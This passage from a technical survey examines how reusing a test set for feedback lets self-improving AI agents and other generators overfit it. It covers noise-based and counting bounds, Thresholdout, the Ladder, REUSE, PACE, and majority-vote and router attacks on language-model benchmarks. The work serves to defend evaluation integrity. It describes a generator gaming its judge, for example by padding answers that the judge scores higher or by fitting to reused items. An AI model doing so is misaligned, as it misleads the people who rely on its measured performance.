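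This again controls only an average, but Jung and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds with high probability for all replies together. In their proof, they imagine replacing the reused set after the last round with one drawn from all the sets that could have led to the same transcript, each weighted by its probability given the transcript. The replacement has exactly the same statistical relationship to the transcript as the original, so if the judge's replies were close to the averages on the original set, they must also be close to the averages on the replacement.

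The judge gave its replies before the replacement set was drawn, so it cannot have fitted them to that particular set. The replies can be reliably close to the set's average only if they are close to the average over all the sets that might have been drawn. Because the transcript of a private judge reveals little about any item, this average is close to the population average. A private judge whose replies are accurate on its own set is therefore also accurate on fresh items.

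Feedback must be both accurate on the reused set and private. Exact scores are perfectly accurate but not private, and the majority-vote attack exploits this. A judge that replied with pure noise would be perfectly private, but its replies would be useless because they would contain no information about performance.

### Why noise raises the limit from n to n²

To make a score private, the judge adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each reply. Replacing one of $n$ items changes the exact score by at most $1/n$, so a single reply reveals about $1/(n\sigma)$ about that item. After $k$ rounds the total is about $\sqrt k/(n\sigma)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The judge wants replies within $\tau$ of the truth, which limits the noise to about $\tau$. The argument about swapping items requires the total privacy loss to be at most about $\tau$ too. Together these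 conditions give

$$\frac{\sqrt k}{n\tau}\lesssim\tau,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\lesssim n^2\tau^4.$$

Adding noise to the scores slows the majority-vote attack. The attack relies on differences in luck between random submissions, whose scores vary by only 0.5 points on a test of 10,000 items. If the judge adds fresh noise of 1 point to every score, whether a submission appears to beat 50% depends more on the noise than on the items. The attack then needs about 1,230 rounds to gain 5 points, five times as many as without the noise.

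On 100,000 items, chance variation in the scores of random submissions shrinks to 0.16 points, but the judge can add as much noise as before. The attack then needs about 101,000 rounds, compared with 2,470 against exact scores. With this noise, a tenfold increase in items raises the number of rounds needed by a factor of 82. In general, noise multiplies the number of rounds by $1+4n\sigma^2$. Without noise, that number is already proportional to $n$, so with noise it grows as $n^2$. Submitting the same work repeatedly to average out the noise does not help, because each repetition uses a round.

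Dwork and colleagues proved the first such guarantee in the paper that founded the field. Their noisy judge needs about $\sqrt k/\tau^{2.5}$ items. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, reduced this to $\sqrt k/\tau^2$, which is the formula above solved for $n$. They also extended the guarantee from averages to any statistic that changes by at most $1/n$ when one item changes, such as the lowest error rate that any decision tree of a given size achieves on the data.

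The newer method of Gribelyuk and colleagues raises this limit to about $n^2\tau^2$ rounds, which is 400 times as many at a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Their theorem doesn't specify the power of its logarithmic factors, so a developer can't yet use it to calculate how many rounds a particular test set supports.

Cohen and colleagues extend their attack on deterministic judges to judges with $r$ private random bits. An opponent with unlimited computing power can make such a judge fail within about $n\log n+r$ queries, so the judge needs about $n^2$ random bits to last $n^2$ rounds.

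A judge can even answer exponentially many queries, but doing so takes a lot of computation. Bassily and colleagues analyze a judge that normally answers from a model of the whole population of items. It uses the real items only to check the model's answers privately, and corrects the model when a check fails. Repeated correct predictions use up almost none of the test set's capacity for feedback. But the running time grows with the number of possible items, and items with just 300 yes/no attributes have more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. This rules the method out for questions written in ordinary language.

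Real projects often mix different kinds of feedback, such as noisy scores during development and a few yes/no decisions at the end. Dwork and colleagues handle such mixtures with max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which a transcript can change the probability of any dataset. Short transcripts have low max-information, and so do differentially private ones, at least in the strict form with $\delta'=0$. The max-information of successive stages adds up, so one budget can cover the whole project.

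### The bounds at realistic sizes

The number of scores a test set can support grows fastest with its size when the judge adds noise, but real test sets have a few thousand items, and at that size the constant factors matter more. The next table compares three ways of releasing scores with 95% confidence and a tolerance of 5 points. In the first, the judge rounds scores to whole points, and the counting bound limits how many it can release. In the second, the judge splits its items into separate batches and uses each batch only once. In the third, the judge adds Gaussian noise, and the number of scores comes from solving the formula of Jung and colleagues numerically.

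| Items | Whole-point scores | A new batch for each score | Scores with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 107 | 63 | about 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,082 | 504 | about 830 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,833 | about 4,160 | about 65,000 |

With 10,000 items, Jung and colleagues' formula does not guarantee even one noisy score, although 738 items are enough for one exact score on a system fixed in advance. Adding noise starts to support more rounds of feedback than using separate batches at around 600,000 items, and more than rounding scores to whole points at somewhat over a million. The formula was already a large improvement on earlier ones, and Jung and colleagues cite the enormous datasets required as a major reason this research had done little to change practice.

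Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, tested whether worst-case bounds on error are too loose by attacking a noisy evaluator that had 5,000 items. The attack asks many queries that do not depend on each other, then combines the replies into one adaptive query designed to have the largest possible error. Even with 50,000 queries, the attack's typical error was within a factor of 2.5 of their best upper bound, so the bound is fairly tight as a limit on *error*.

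The bound is much less tight for the number of rounds than for the error. The error $\tau$ of a noisy judge grows only as the fourth root of the number of rounds $k$, so a factor of 2.5 in error corresponds to a factor of about 39 in rounds. Even a good bound on error can therefore badly underestimate how many rounds of feedback a test set can support.

Rogers and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a method called Guess and Check. The judge uses one part of its data to guess an answer and a margin of error, then checks the guess on the other part. As long as guesses pass, the generator learns very little about the data used for checking, and only failures use up much of the budget. In tests with up to 40,000 queries, only a few of them designed to overfit, the method could guarantee about a hundred times as many answers as the best bound for noise alone. With about 2,000 items or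 more, it also beat separate batches. The gain came from checking for overfitting instead of assuming it had happened.

The guarantee no longer holds once a generator exceeds its allowance, but the generator may not have overfitted. The actual gap between its scores on reused and unseen items depends on how it uses the feedback. Bertran and colleagues ran AI research agents on five classification tasks with up to 50 one-bit replies each. The gaps were between 0 and 1.9 points, within the guaranteed margins in all five cases. Jung and colleagues suggest that ordinary analysts overfit less than the theory permits because they may choose queries whose answers the transcript has barely shifted, whereas an attacker looks for the ones it has shifted most.

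None of these limits applies to the proxy gap, which a single bit of feedback can open. Once a generator learns that a judge scored a padded version of its answers above a concise one, it can pad every later answer and raise its score on fresh items as well as reused ones.

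## Rules for releasing feedback that keep a test set reusable

The counting bounds assume that every reply gives the developer new information. In practice, most replies give little, because the revision scores about as well as the developer expected or fails to beat the best version so far. An evaluator can therefore make its test items last longer by giving details only when a result is less predictable. Several published rules work this way, but they protect only against the generalization gap.

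### Correcting only misleading training scores

A developer usually has a training set as well as a holdout, and can look at the training set as often as needed. But training scores become misleading once the generator overfits the training set. Dwork and colleagues designed a rule called Thresholdout that uses the holdout only to detect this overfitting. The judge starts with both sets, a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, and handles each submission as follows.

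1. Compute the average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by no more than $T$, release the training score.
3. If they differ by more, release the holdout score plus random noise, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The judge also adds noise to $T$ so that a generator cannot work out the holdout score by finding exactly where the replies change.

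The whole series of replies is differentially private, in the sense defined above, with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{2B}{\sigma n},\ \ \delta'=0,\qquad\text{and also with}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt{32\,B\ln(2/\delta')}}{\sigma n}\ \text{ for any }\delta'>0.$$

Neither formula contains the number of submissions. A reply from step 2 reveals only that two scores roughly agreed, and it adds nothing to the privacy loss in the analysis. The judge can therefore check a number of submissions exponential in $n$, as long as the number of corrections stays below order $n^2$.

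Dwork and colleagues set $T=3\tau/4$ and $\sigma=\tau/(96\ln(4m/\beta))$ to keep every reply within $\tau$ of the average on fresh items. Here $m$ is the maximum number of submissions and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The guarantee lasts until the training score has been wrong by more than $\tau/2$ on $B$ submissions. For 100 submissions, ten corrections, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout items.

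Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use, and they tested looser ones on data with no real relationship between attributes and labels. They generated 20,000 examples, each with a coin-flip label and 10,000 random attributes, and put half in the training set and half in the holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. About 500 attributes pass this filter by chance. The analyst then predicted each label by taking a vote of the chosen attributes.

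With 500 attributes, this classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, although no classifier could do better than 50% on fresh data. The calculation for the majority-vote attack gives the same figure. On average, the correlation between an attribute that passes the filter and the holdout labels is about 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and combining 500 of these attributes in a vote gives 63% accuracy on the holdout.

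When the analyst instead read the holdout through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the classifier did not overfit the holdout. The accuracy Thresholdout reported could still be off by up to 4 points, because it returns the training score unchanged when the training and holdout scores are within the threshold of each other. In a second version of the data, 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment shows that the rule can work with 10,000 items, a size the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

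Much of the data the theorem requires is needed because the judge supplies corrected scores. In the same paper, Dwork and colleagues describe SparseValidate, which answers any yes/no question about the holdout and stops after a fixed number of positive answers. Suppose each question is whether the training and holdout scores differ by more than 2.5 points, and the judge stops after 100 questions or ten warnings. Across all possible histories of warnings, at most $1.9\times10^{13}$ different submissions can arise. By the union bound, about 27,000 items are enough to guarantee that every training score that passes without a warning is within 5 points of the truth. That is about 2,000 times fewer than Thresholdout needs, but the generator does not learn the correct score from a warning. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset for the corrections.

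Both rules need a training score that is usually about right. A model that has memorized its training examples scores close to 100% on them regardless of its real ability. If most submitted models have done this, nearly every submission triggers a correction, and the budget of $B$ corrections runs out after about $B$ submissions. The judge can replace the training score with any other guess, such as a score on separate development data, and the guarantee still holds.

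### Reporting only new records

A developer choosing among versions of a system may need to know only which version is best and how good it is, rather than the score of every version. Blum and Hardt built the Ladder for this purpose, to replace the ordinary competition leaderboard.

The judge keeps the best score so far, $R$, and a step size $\eta$. If a new submission beats $R$ by more than $\eta$, the judge rounds the new score to a multiple of $\eta$, releases it and makes it the new $R$. Otherwise it repeats the old $R$, whether the submission was nearly as good or useless.

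Blum and Hardt measure accuracy by the *leaderboard error*. With scores where higher is better, it is

$$\max_{t\le k}\Big|\max_{i\le t}J(f_i)-R_t\Big|,$$

the largest difference, at any time, between the true quality of the best submission so far and the number on display. This promises less than Thresholdout, which estimates the score of *every* submission while its budget lasts. The weaker promise is what lets the Ladder avoid the limit of about $n^2$ queries, because the theorems behind that limit concern judges that must answer more than half of all queries accurately. It also allows the Ladder to work without noise and without a training set.

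The proof counts transcripts. The displayed score can only rise, and each rise is at least about $\eta$, so there can be at most about $1/\eta$ of them. A transcript is therefore a staircase, and to describe it one only has to list the rounds with a rise and the height of each new step. This takes about $\log_2(k/\eta)$ bits for each rise, however many submissions fail in between. By the union bound, the sampling error is then of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/(\eta n)}$, and the step size adds another $\eta$. Small steps allow too many staircases and large steps blur the score. The best compromise makes the two errors about equal, and gives a leaderboard error of order

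$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simplified the rule so that the judge displays the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. The rounding makes a separate margin unnecessary, and the possible staircases of displayed scores become easy to count exactly. With steps of 2.5 points, a total error of 5 points and 95% confidence, 100 submissions require about 30,000 items and 10,000 submissions about 95,000. If the judge instead gave an unrestricted yes/no reply to every submission, the earlier formula would require about 15,000 items for 100 submissions but 1.4 million for 10,000. The Ladder is therefore most useful in long projects with few real advances.

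Zheng points out that under the cube-root bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, a display precision of 10 points takes about a thousand items and a precision of 1 point takes about a million.

Choosing the step size in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also propose a version that doesn't need one. It compares the new submission with the best so far item by item, and releases the new score if the gain is larger than one standard error of the difference. They tested it with a majority-vote attack adapted to the Ladder. The attack combines only the submissions that set a new record. On 4,000 labels, the error in the final score was no larger than would be expected from picking the best of the same number of random submissions. Each record makes the next one harder to set, so $k$ random submissions produce only about $\log k$ records.

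They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with small changes among the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred, so the replay could not show that the Ladder prevents it. The replay also could not show how the teams would have worked with less feedback, because they had written all their submissions in response to Kaggle's scores.

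Zheng found an attack on the version without a step size. The generator submits a list of answers that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a one with a zero in each new submission. A swap that corrects both answers raises the score by two items, which exceeds the standard error of about 1.4 items for such a small change. The judge therefore reports the gain, and the generator can keep correcting answers two at a time. A fixed step size prevents this because it does not shrink when two submissions are nearly identical.

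Multiple accounts weaken every version that keeps a separate record for each participant. A generator with $M$ accounts can see $M$ separate sequences of record scores, and Zheng's bound on the error grows to order $(M\log k/n)^{1/3}$. If it opens a new account for every submission, each submission sets a record because it is the account's first, and the Ladder becomes an ordinary leaderboard. Several AI agents that share their results would have the same effect as one participant with several accounts. Blum and Hardt propose a safer version that runs one Ladder for each *rank* on the leaderboard and compares every new submission with all of them, regardless of who sent it.

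Showing ranks without scores does not solve the problem either. In another of Zheng's attacks, a generator with two accounts changes one answer at a time and checks which account ranks higher. If the ranks are exact, the generator eventually gets every answer right.

No rule can reduce leaderboard error below order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for submissions fixed in advance. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, came closer to this limit by adding noise to both the comparison and the released score, reducing the error to about $n^{-0.4}$. At 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, the original Ladder's rate corresponds to an error of 4.6 points, the noisy version's to 2.5 and the limit to 1. Hardt also proved that a leaderboard that releases only scores close to the exact ones cannot beat the rate $n^{-1/3}$, so noise or some other departure from the exact score is necessary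 to do better. An attack based on this proof caused large errors in the original Ladder but not in the noisy version.

Hardt saw an obstacle to building a better leaderboard. A generator can extract the answer to any query from a leaderboard by submitting gradually improving versions of the query until one sets a record, so a better leaderboard would have given a better general method of answering adaptive queries than any known in 2017. Gribelyuk and colleagues have since provided such a method, described above. It removes this obstacle but does not by itself provide the better leaderboard.

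### Releasing only the decision

The Ladder still reveals a score whenever a submission sets a new record. A self-improving agent needs less feedback, only whether to keep each revision. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats each approval as a hypothesis test and releases a single bit, for approval or rejection. It aims to limit the chance of approving even one unacceptable modification in the whole sequence. It also counts the counterfactual hypotheses, which would have been tested if earlier replies had been different.

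Sun and colleagues apply this idea to self-improving agents in a rule called REUSE. In round $t$, the generator proposes up to $K$ candidates to replace the current system. The judge runs each candidate and the current system on the reused set. It then names one candidate as the new system or rejects them all, and the generator receives no other information about the set.

On pass/fail items, only those where the two systems differ carry information about which is better. Let $M$ be the number of such items and $n_+$ the number on which the candidate passes and the current system fails. If the candidate is no better, it wins each disagreement with a probability of at most one half. The sign test therefore asks how often a fair coin would do as well:

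$$\pi(n_+,M)=\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(M,\tfrac12)\ge n_+\big).$$

If a candidate wins 65 of 100 disagreements, this probability is 0.0018. That would be strong evidence for a single revision fixed in advance, but it is weaker evidence in a long adaptive run. REUSE counts histories to calculate how much weaker.

Suppose $p$ candidates have won promotion before round $t$. Those promotions could have happened in any $p$ of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, so the number of possible histories is $H=\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$. As with the transcripts counted earlier, the full list is fixed before the judge draws its items, so the sign test is valid for every comparison on it. REUSE divides its total error rate $\alpha$ among these comparisons, giving each one

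$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{1}{t(t+1)}\cdot\frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{K\,H}.$$

The factor $K$ beside $H$ accounts for the candidates in the current round. The first fraction adds up to 1 over infinitely many rounds, and the second does so over any number of promotions, so the developer does not have to fix the number of rounds in advance. In its standard form, REUSE allocates half of $\delta_{t,p}$ to the sign test and half to a lower bound for the size of the gain. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every promotion in the run is then a real improvement on fresh items.

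The standard of evidence rises quickly if the judge tests many candidates. At $\alpha=0.05$ with eight candidates, a candidate must win at least 67 of 100 disagreements in the first round, and 89 of 100 in round 100 after three promotions. If the developer instead uses other data to decide when to consult the reused set, and sends one candidate each time, the fourth candidate after three promotions needs to win only 70 of 100.

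Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset about forest cover, where the task was to tell one type of forest from the other six. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning pipeline. They compared REUSE with three other rules: accepting the highest scorer whenever it beat the current system, testing each candidate at the 5% level, and splitting the 5% evenly over all 1,600 possible comparisons in a run. Each rule ran 30 times with a reused set of 2,000 items and 30 times with 10,000. They estimated the true gain of every promotion on another 50,000 items that no rule could use. In the table, false promotions are totals over 30 runs, and gains are average final improvements in percentage points.

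| Rule | False / all promotions, 2,000 items | True gain | False / all promotions, 10,000 items | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorer | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| 5% for each candidate | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% split over 1,600 comparisons | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

Accepting the highest scorer produced a false promotion about one time in five, yet the final systems were as good on average as those REUSE produced. Most false promotions did little damage, and later gains made up for it. In this experiment, REUSE helped by letting a developer trust each promotion and state a guaranteed minimum for the total gain. With 2,000 items, the best of its lower bounds certified 3.1 of the 7.0 points on average, and with 10,000 items, 5.3 of 7.2.

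The averages were equal at 2,000 items, but four of the 30 REUSE runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, more than any run of the other rules. The remaining 26 averaged 6.5. The median run gained 6.9 points with REUSE and 7.2 with the highest-scorer rule.

REUSE searched for candidates differently from the other rules, so its gains are hard to attribute to its test. It improved a draft on 20,000 development examples until the draft had a clear advantage on them, and only then submitted it to the reused set. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it used the reused set only about four times per 200 rounds. Sun and colleagues also ran a variant that tested one candidate on the reused set in every round. This variant made no false promotions either, but at 2,000 items it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, fewer than the evenly split test. The strict test explains the absence of false promotions,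 but most of the progress at this size depended on using the reused set rarely.

To isolate the test's effect, Sun and colleagues ran another follow-up in which they cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening, so that poor drafts would reach the reused set of 10,000 items. REUSE rejected all nine drafts that were no better than the current system, and none of its 47 promotions were false. The same procedure without the test made six false promotions in ten runs.

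### Whether to correct for the whole run

REUSE makes each test stricter to account for all the other tests that might have taken place. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) argues that self-improving agents do not need this adjustment. PACE tests every candidate at the same level, however long the run has been, and collects evidence one item at a time.

The test works like a series of bets. The judge starts with a stake of 1 and looks at the items on which the candidate and the current system differ. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time the candidate wins and by 0.5 each time it loses. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The judge accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins, and rejects it if the items run out first. This limit holds no matter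 when the judge stops, so the judge can check the stake after each item without raising the error rate.

ZayxShawn argues against a correction for the whole run on practical and statistical grounds. A fixed correction such as the even split requires the number of tests in advance, which is unknown in an open-ended run, and it uses up its error rate so fast that it misses real gains. PACE also compared well with a rule that adjusts its strictness over time to limit the share of false acceptances. In a test with one large improvement hidden among useless edits, that rule missed the improvement entirely at the 1% level. The statistical argument is that each decision has its own 5% limit, so the error per decision does not build up as it does when an agent keeps every change that raises its score.

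In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) worked on school mathematics problems, and a separate model proposed edits to their instructions. The reused set had 40 items. When the hidden improvement was available, the simple rule of keeping every higher-scoring edit accepted about three edits per run, and a check on 120 fresh problems found that 30–42% of these acceptances were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement and needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule, since it could stop early. When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, at least 72% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run, and performance held steady.

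Sun and colleagues reply that the 5% limit itself assumes the candidate was written independently of the test items. The bets are fair only under that assumption, and adaptive reuse breaks it. Once earlier decisions on the same items have shaped the candidate, it may win more than half of the disagreements on those items while being no better on others, even if the generator never sees a score.

They prove the point with a construction for rules that accept a candidate when its measured advantage passes a fixed threshold. The generator pairs each real improvement with an arbitrary change that is useless on average, and sizes the improvement so that the judge accepts the pair only if the arbitrary change happens to suit the test items. After enough acceptances, the generator combines the accepted arbitrary changes into a final candidate with no real improvement. The judge accepts this candidate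 because every part of it suits the test items. To prevent this, the threshold must rise with the number of earlier promotions at about the rate REUSE uses. The construction uses continuous scores and a generator designed to mislead, so it does not show that PACE fails in ordinary use.

ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee covers each candidate separately and leaves the effect of reuse to experiment. Even without adaptation, 200 useless candidates could produce up to ten false acceptances on average. The PACE experiments give little evidence about adaptation, because PACE accepted at most about one edit per run and the generator could learn very little from its decisions.

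The Covertype experiment comes closer to testing the dispute. The rule that tests each candidate at 5%, which Sun and colleagues call PACE-style, made 4 false promotions in 30 runs at 2,000 items and 3 at 10,000. However, it was a stand-in for PACE that used a fixed number of items instead of the betting test, and it let the generator see scores on the reused set. Its few errors suggest that testing each decision separately is often good enough for making progress, but a developer who needs every promotion to be real cannot rely on it. The even split lost two thirds of the available gain at 2,000 items, which supports ZayxShawn's position on how much gain is lost to correction, but the support is much weaker at 10,000.

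### What the generator gives up

All of these rules can miss small gains. Suppose a revision is truly 2 points better than the current system because their results differ on 10% of items and the revision wins 60% of those. On 2,000 items, an agent that keeps every higher-scoring revision would almost certainly accept it. Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points would return the training score, so the holdout could not confirm a gain of this size. The original Ladder with a step of 2.5 points would usually report no change. REUSE, testing one candidate at a time, would accept the revision about 60% of the time if it were the first candidate tested, but only about one time in seven if it were the fourth, after three promotions.

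More test items solve the problem for REUSE, which would accept the same revision almost every time with 10,000 items, but not for PACE at its standard settings. A bet of half the stake loses money in the long run unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A revision that wins 60% therefore has less than an even chance of acceptance, however large the test set is. With smaller bets, PACE would detect it but would take longer to accept large improvements.

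A generator can avoid the loss by combining several small improvements into one submission. The drafts in the Covertype experiment did this, and at 2,000 items the median REUSE run had 3 promotions, compared with 13 for the highest-scorer rule. But testing the combined submission cannot show which changes helped, and a harmful change can be accepted along with useful ones.

The generator also gets less detail about its mistakes because, under REUSE, the only information it receives about the reused set is which candidates were promoted. To compensate, Sun and colleagues gave the generator its accuracy on the development examples, along with error rates for 14 subgroups of them. This feedback doesn't weaken the guarantee, even if the generator overfits the development examples, because they are separate from the reused set. However, it requires additional labelled data. In one experiment,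 the development set had 20,000 examples and the reused set had 2,000.

The rules differ in how they handle continued use. Thresholdout stops answering when its budget is used up, and the developer then needs a new holdout. REUSE never stops, but every consultation makes later tests stricter, even if the judge rejects all the candidates. A generator that submits trivial changes for judging therefore makes its later improvements harder to prove. The Ladder's error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of failed submissions, so they have little effect. PACE has no budget for the run as a whole, so it can continue indefinitely at the same standard, but the expected number of false acceptances keeps growing.

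## Feedback on several criteria and feedback in words

The rules above release at most one score or decision per submission, but LLM judges usually produce more. The judge in Anthropic's web-design loop produced four scores and a written critique in every iteration. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests LLM judges that return a verdict and an explanation for each rubric criterion, and *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for building such judges, requires a written reason for every verdict. This detail helps a generator improve its work, but it can also reveal more about the reused set.

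### Why several scores reveal more than one

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks with 200 yes/no items each. If the judge reports only the total, the majority-vote attack described earlier reaches 60% after 100 rounds. If the judge reports a score for each task, the generator can decide separately for each task whether to keep or reverse a submission's answers, and it reaches about 71% after 100 rounds. With $d$ tasks of equal size, the false gain is roughly $\frac1\pi\sqrt{dk/n}$, so $k$ rounds with separate scores produce about the same false gain as $dk$ rounds with a single total.

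The counting bound also becomes stricter. With 10,000 items and a tolerance of 5 points, it allows ten rounds of feedback if each round returns one whole-point score, but only two if each round returns four.

A rubric usually applies every criterion to every item, so its scores can rise and fall together and carry less information than the same number of independent scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges grade 2,377 student essays. Sub-scores given in one call partly reflected the judge's general impression of the essay, an effect known as halo. In a follow-up test, asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. *Autorubric* also uses a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls give a more useful diagnosis but bring the feedback closer to $d$ independent replies.

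### When every submission can be the best

The Ladder protects the reused set because few submissions set a new record. This protection weakens when users disagree about what "best" means.

Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard with $d$ criteria on which users may choose any weights that add up to 1. In each round, the generator submits a model and a user chooses the weights. The judge then estimates the best score under those weights among all the models submitted so far, and doesn't have to report any other model's score.

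*Frontier capacity* measures how often a new submission can become the best. It is the length of the longest sequence of score profiles in which each new profile beats every earlier one by at least a margin $\gamma$ under some permitted weighting. Allouah and Duchi give an example in which three models arrive in turn, with error rates on two criteria of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). Lower is better. Under equal weights, the second model scores 0.4 and beats the first, which scores 0.5. The third also scores 0.5, so an ordinary leaderboard would not report it. But for a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third model scores 0.1, while the earlier two score 0.9 and 0.4. Each new model was therefore the best under some weighting, the later two by at least 0.1.

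With one criterion and a margin of 10 points, at most 11 submissions can become the best in turn. If users compare models on five criteria but look at only one at a time, the limit is 51. If they can weight the criteria however they like, the limit can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a simulation, Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of 4,096 profiles on 36 criteria. For each profile, there was some weighting under which it beat all earlier ones by at least 2 points.

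Their main theorem shows how large the reused set must be. For a fixed small error and chance of failure, the number of items must grow as $\log k$ with the number of submissions $k$ if the number of criteria $d$ is fixed, and as $\sqrt k$ once $d$ is of order $\log k$. Between these two cases, the number of extra items needed because of adaptivity grows exponentially with $d$. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies $\log k$ by 1.5 and $\sqrt k$ by 10.

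The $\sqrt k$ rate matches the one Steinke and Ullman proved for arbitrary adaptive queries, and the proof uses the leaderboard to answer such queries. It starts from a long sequence of profiles that can each become the best in turn. To ask a query about the hidden items, the generator submits a model whose scores equal the next profile plus a small change proportional to the query's average. The change is too small to remove the model's lead, so under the right weighting the judge has to report this model's score. Subtracting the known profile and rescaling then gives the answer to the query. The Ladder would leave most of these submissions unreported, but here each one sets a new record under some weighting.

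Hiding the scores and naming only the winner doesn't restore the $\log k$ rate. The generator can submit two models with the same profile, one carrying the query and the other a known constant. The winner's name shows whether the query's average or the constant is larger, and a few such comparisons locate the average by binary search.

The theorem takes its $\sqrt k$ rate from the earlier lower bounds, so an objection to those bounds also applies to it. Elder (2016) argues in *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* that they depend on "wildly asymmetric scenarios" that don't arise in typical applications. The later result of Nissim and colleagues, described above, answers part of this objection.

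### The Frontier Ladder

A simple extension of the Ladder would compare each new model with earlier ones under the weighting that a user has just requested. This can discard a model that would be the best under a later user's weighting. Suppose the first model is perfect on criterion 1 and fails everything on criterion 2, and the second model does the reverse. If the second arrives when a user asks about criterion 1, it is discarded because it shows no improvement, even though it would be the best possible model for the next user, who asks about criterion 2.

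Allouah and Duchi therefore propose the Frontier Ladder, which keeps a list of noisy score profiles and handles each submission as follows.

1. Find the permitted weighting under which the new model improves most on the list.
2. Check whether this improvement exceeds a threshold, adding noise to the comparison.
3. If it does, add noise to the model's score on every criterion and put the noisy profile on the list. Otherwise leave the list unchanged.
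4. Answer the user with the best score on the list under the requested weighting.

Frontier capacity limits how often step 3 can add a profile. The noise needs to protect only those releases, so the required number of items grows roughly with the square root of the capacity, plus a term in $\log k$. Once the capacity exceeds the number of submissions, the judge may as well add noise to every answer. At a tolerance of 5 points, the paper's general upper limit on the number of profiles is already about 640,000 for two criteria. The theorem also leaves its constant factor unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many items a real benchmark would need.

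### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the danger on stored results from four benchmarks. The attack required no new models because each submission was a *router*, a random rule that sends each prompt to one of two existing models. On HELM Capabilities, the two models were Grok 4 and o3. The generator submitted 2,048 entries to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks. It fixed all the random routers in advance, then used the feedback once to build a final router by majority vote.

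They compared two kinds of feedback. With *scalar* feedback, the judge released a router's average score only when it set a new record. With *Pareto* feedback, the judge released a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The generator then kept the routers whose scores had been released and whose average was above the midpoint between the two original models' averages.

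In the table, the score gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the published best score and the best score on held-out items during a run. A tenth of the 250 runs had a larger gap than the one shown. A *false winner* is a final router that ranked first against the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. Each pair gives the Pareto result first and the scalar result second.

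| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Random routers with released scores | Score gap | False winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 1,018 / 2.2 | 6.36 / 3.86 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 529 / 2.3 | 10.54 / 7.22 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 12,964 / 0.008 | 4.62 / 2.00 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 1,787 / 1.8 | 11.93 / 3.48 | 100% / 61% |
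| Average | | | | 8.36 / 4.14 | 95% / 49% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any run. Pareto feedback gave the generator hundreds or thousands of routers to combine, while scalar feedback gave it about two, or almost none on HELM Lite. The scalar attack's false winners therefore probably came mostly from picking the luckiest of thousands of random routers. Part of the gap on LiveBench is sampling error in the held-out scores, which came from only 408 items.

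When the judge's release rule also required a lead of more than half a point under some weighting, false winners on HELM Capabilities fell to 67% with Pareto feedback and 8% with scalar feedback. With much larger margins, the rule began to withhold real improvements.

The attacks show that the vulnerability exists. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often it arises in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the gains hold on fresh items. Real models may also use little of the frontier capacity. If better models tend to be better on every criterion, changing the weights rarely changes the winner.

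### What a critique can tell a generator

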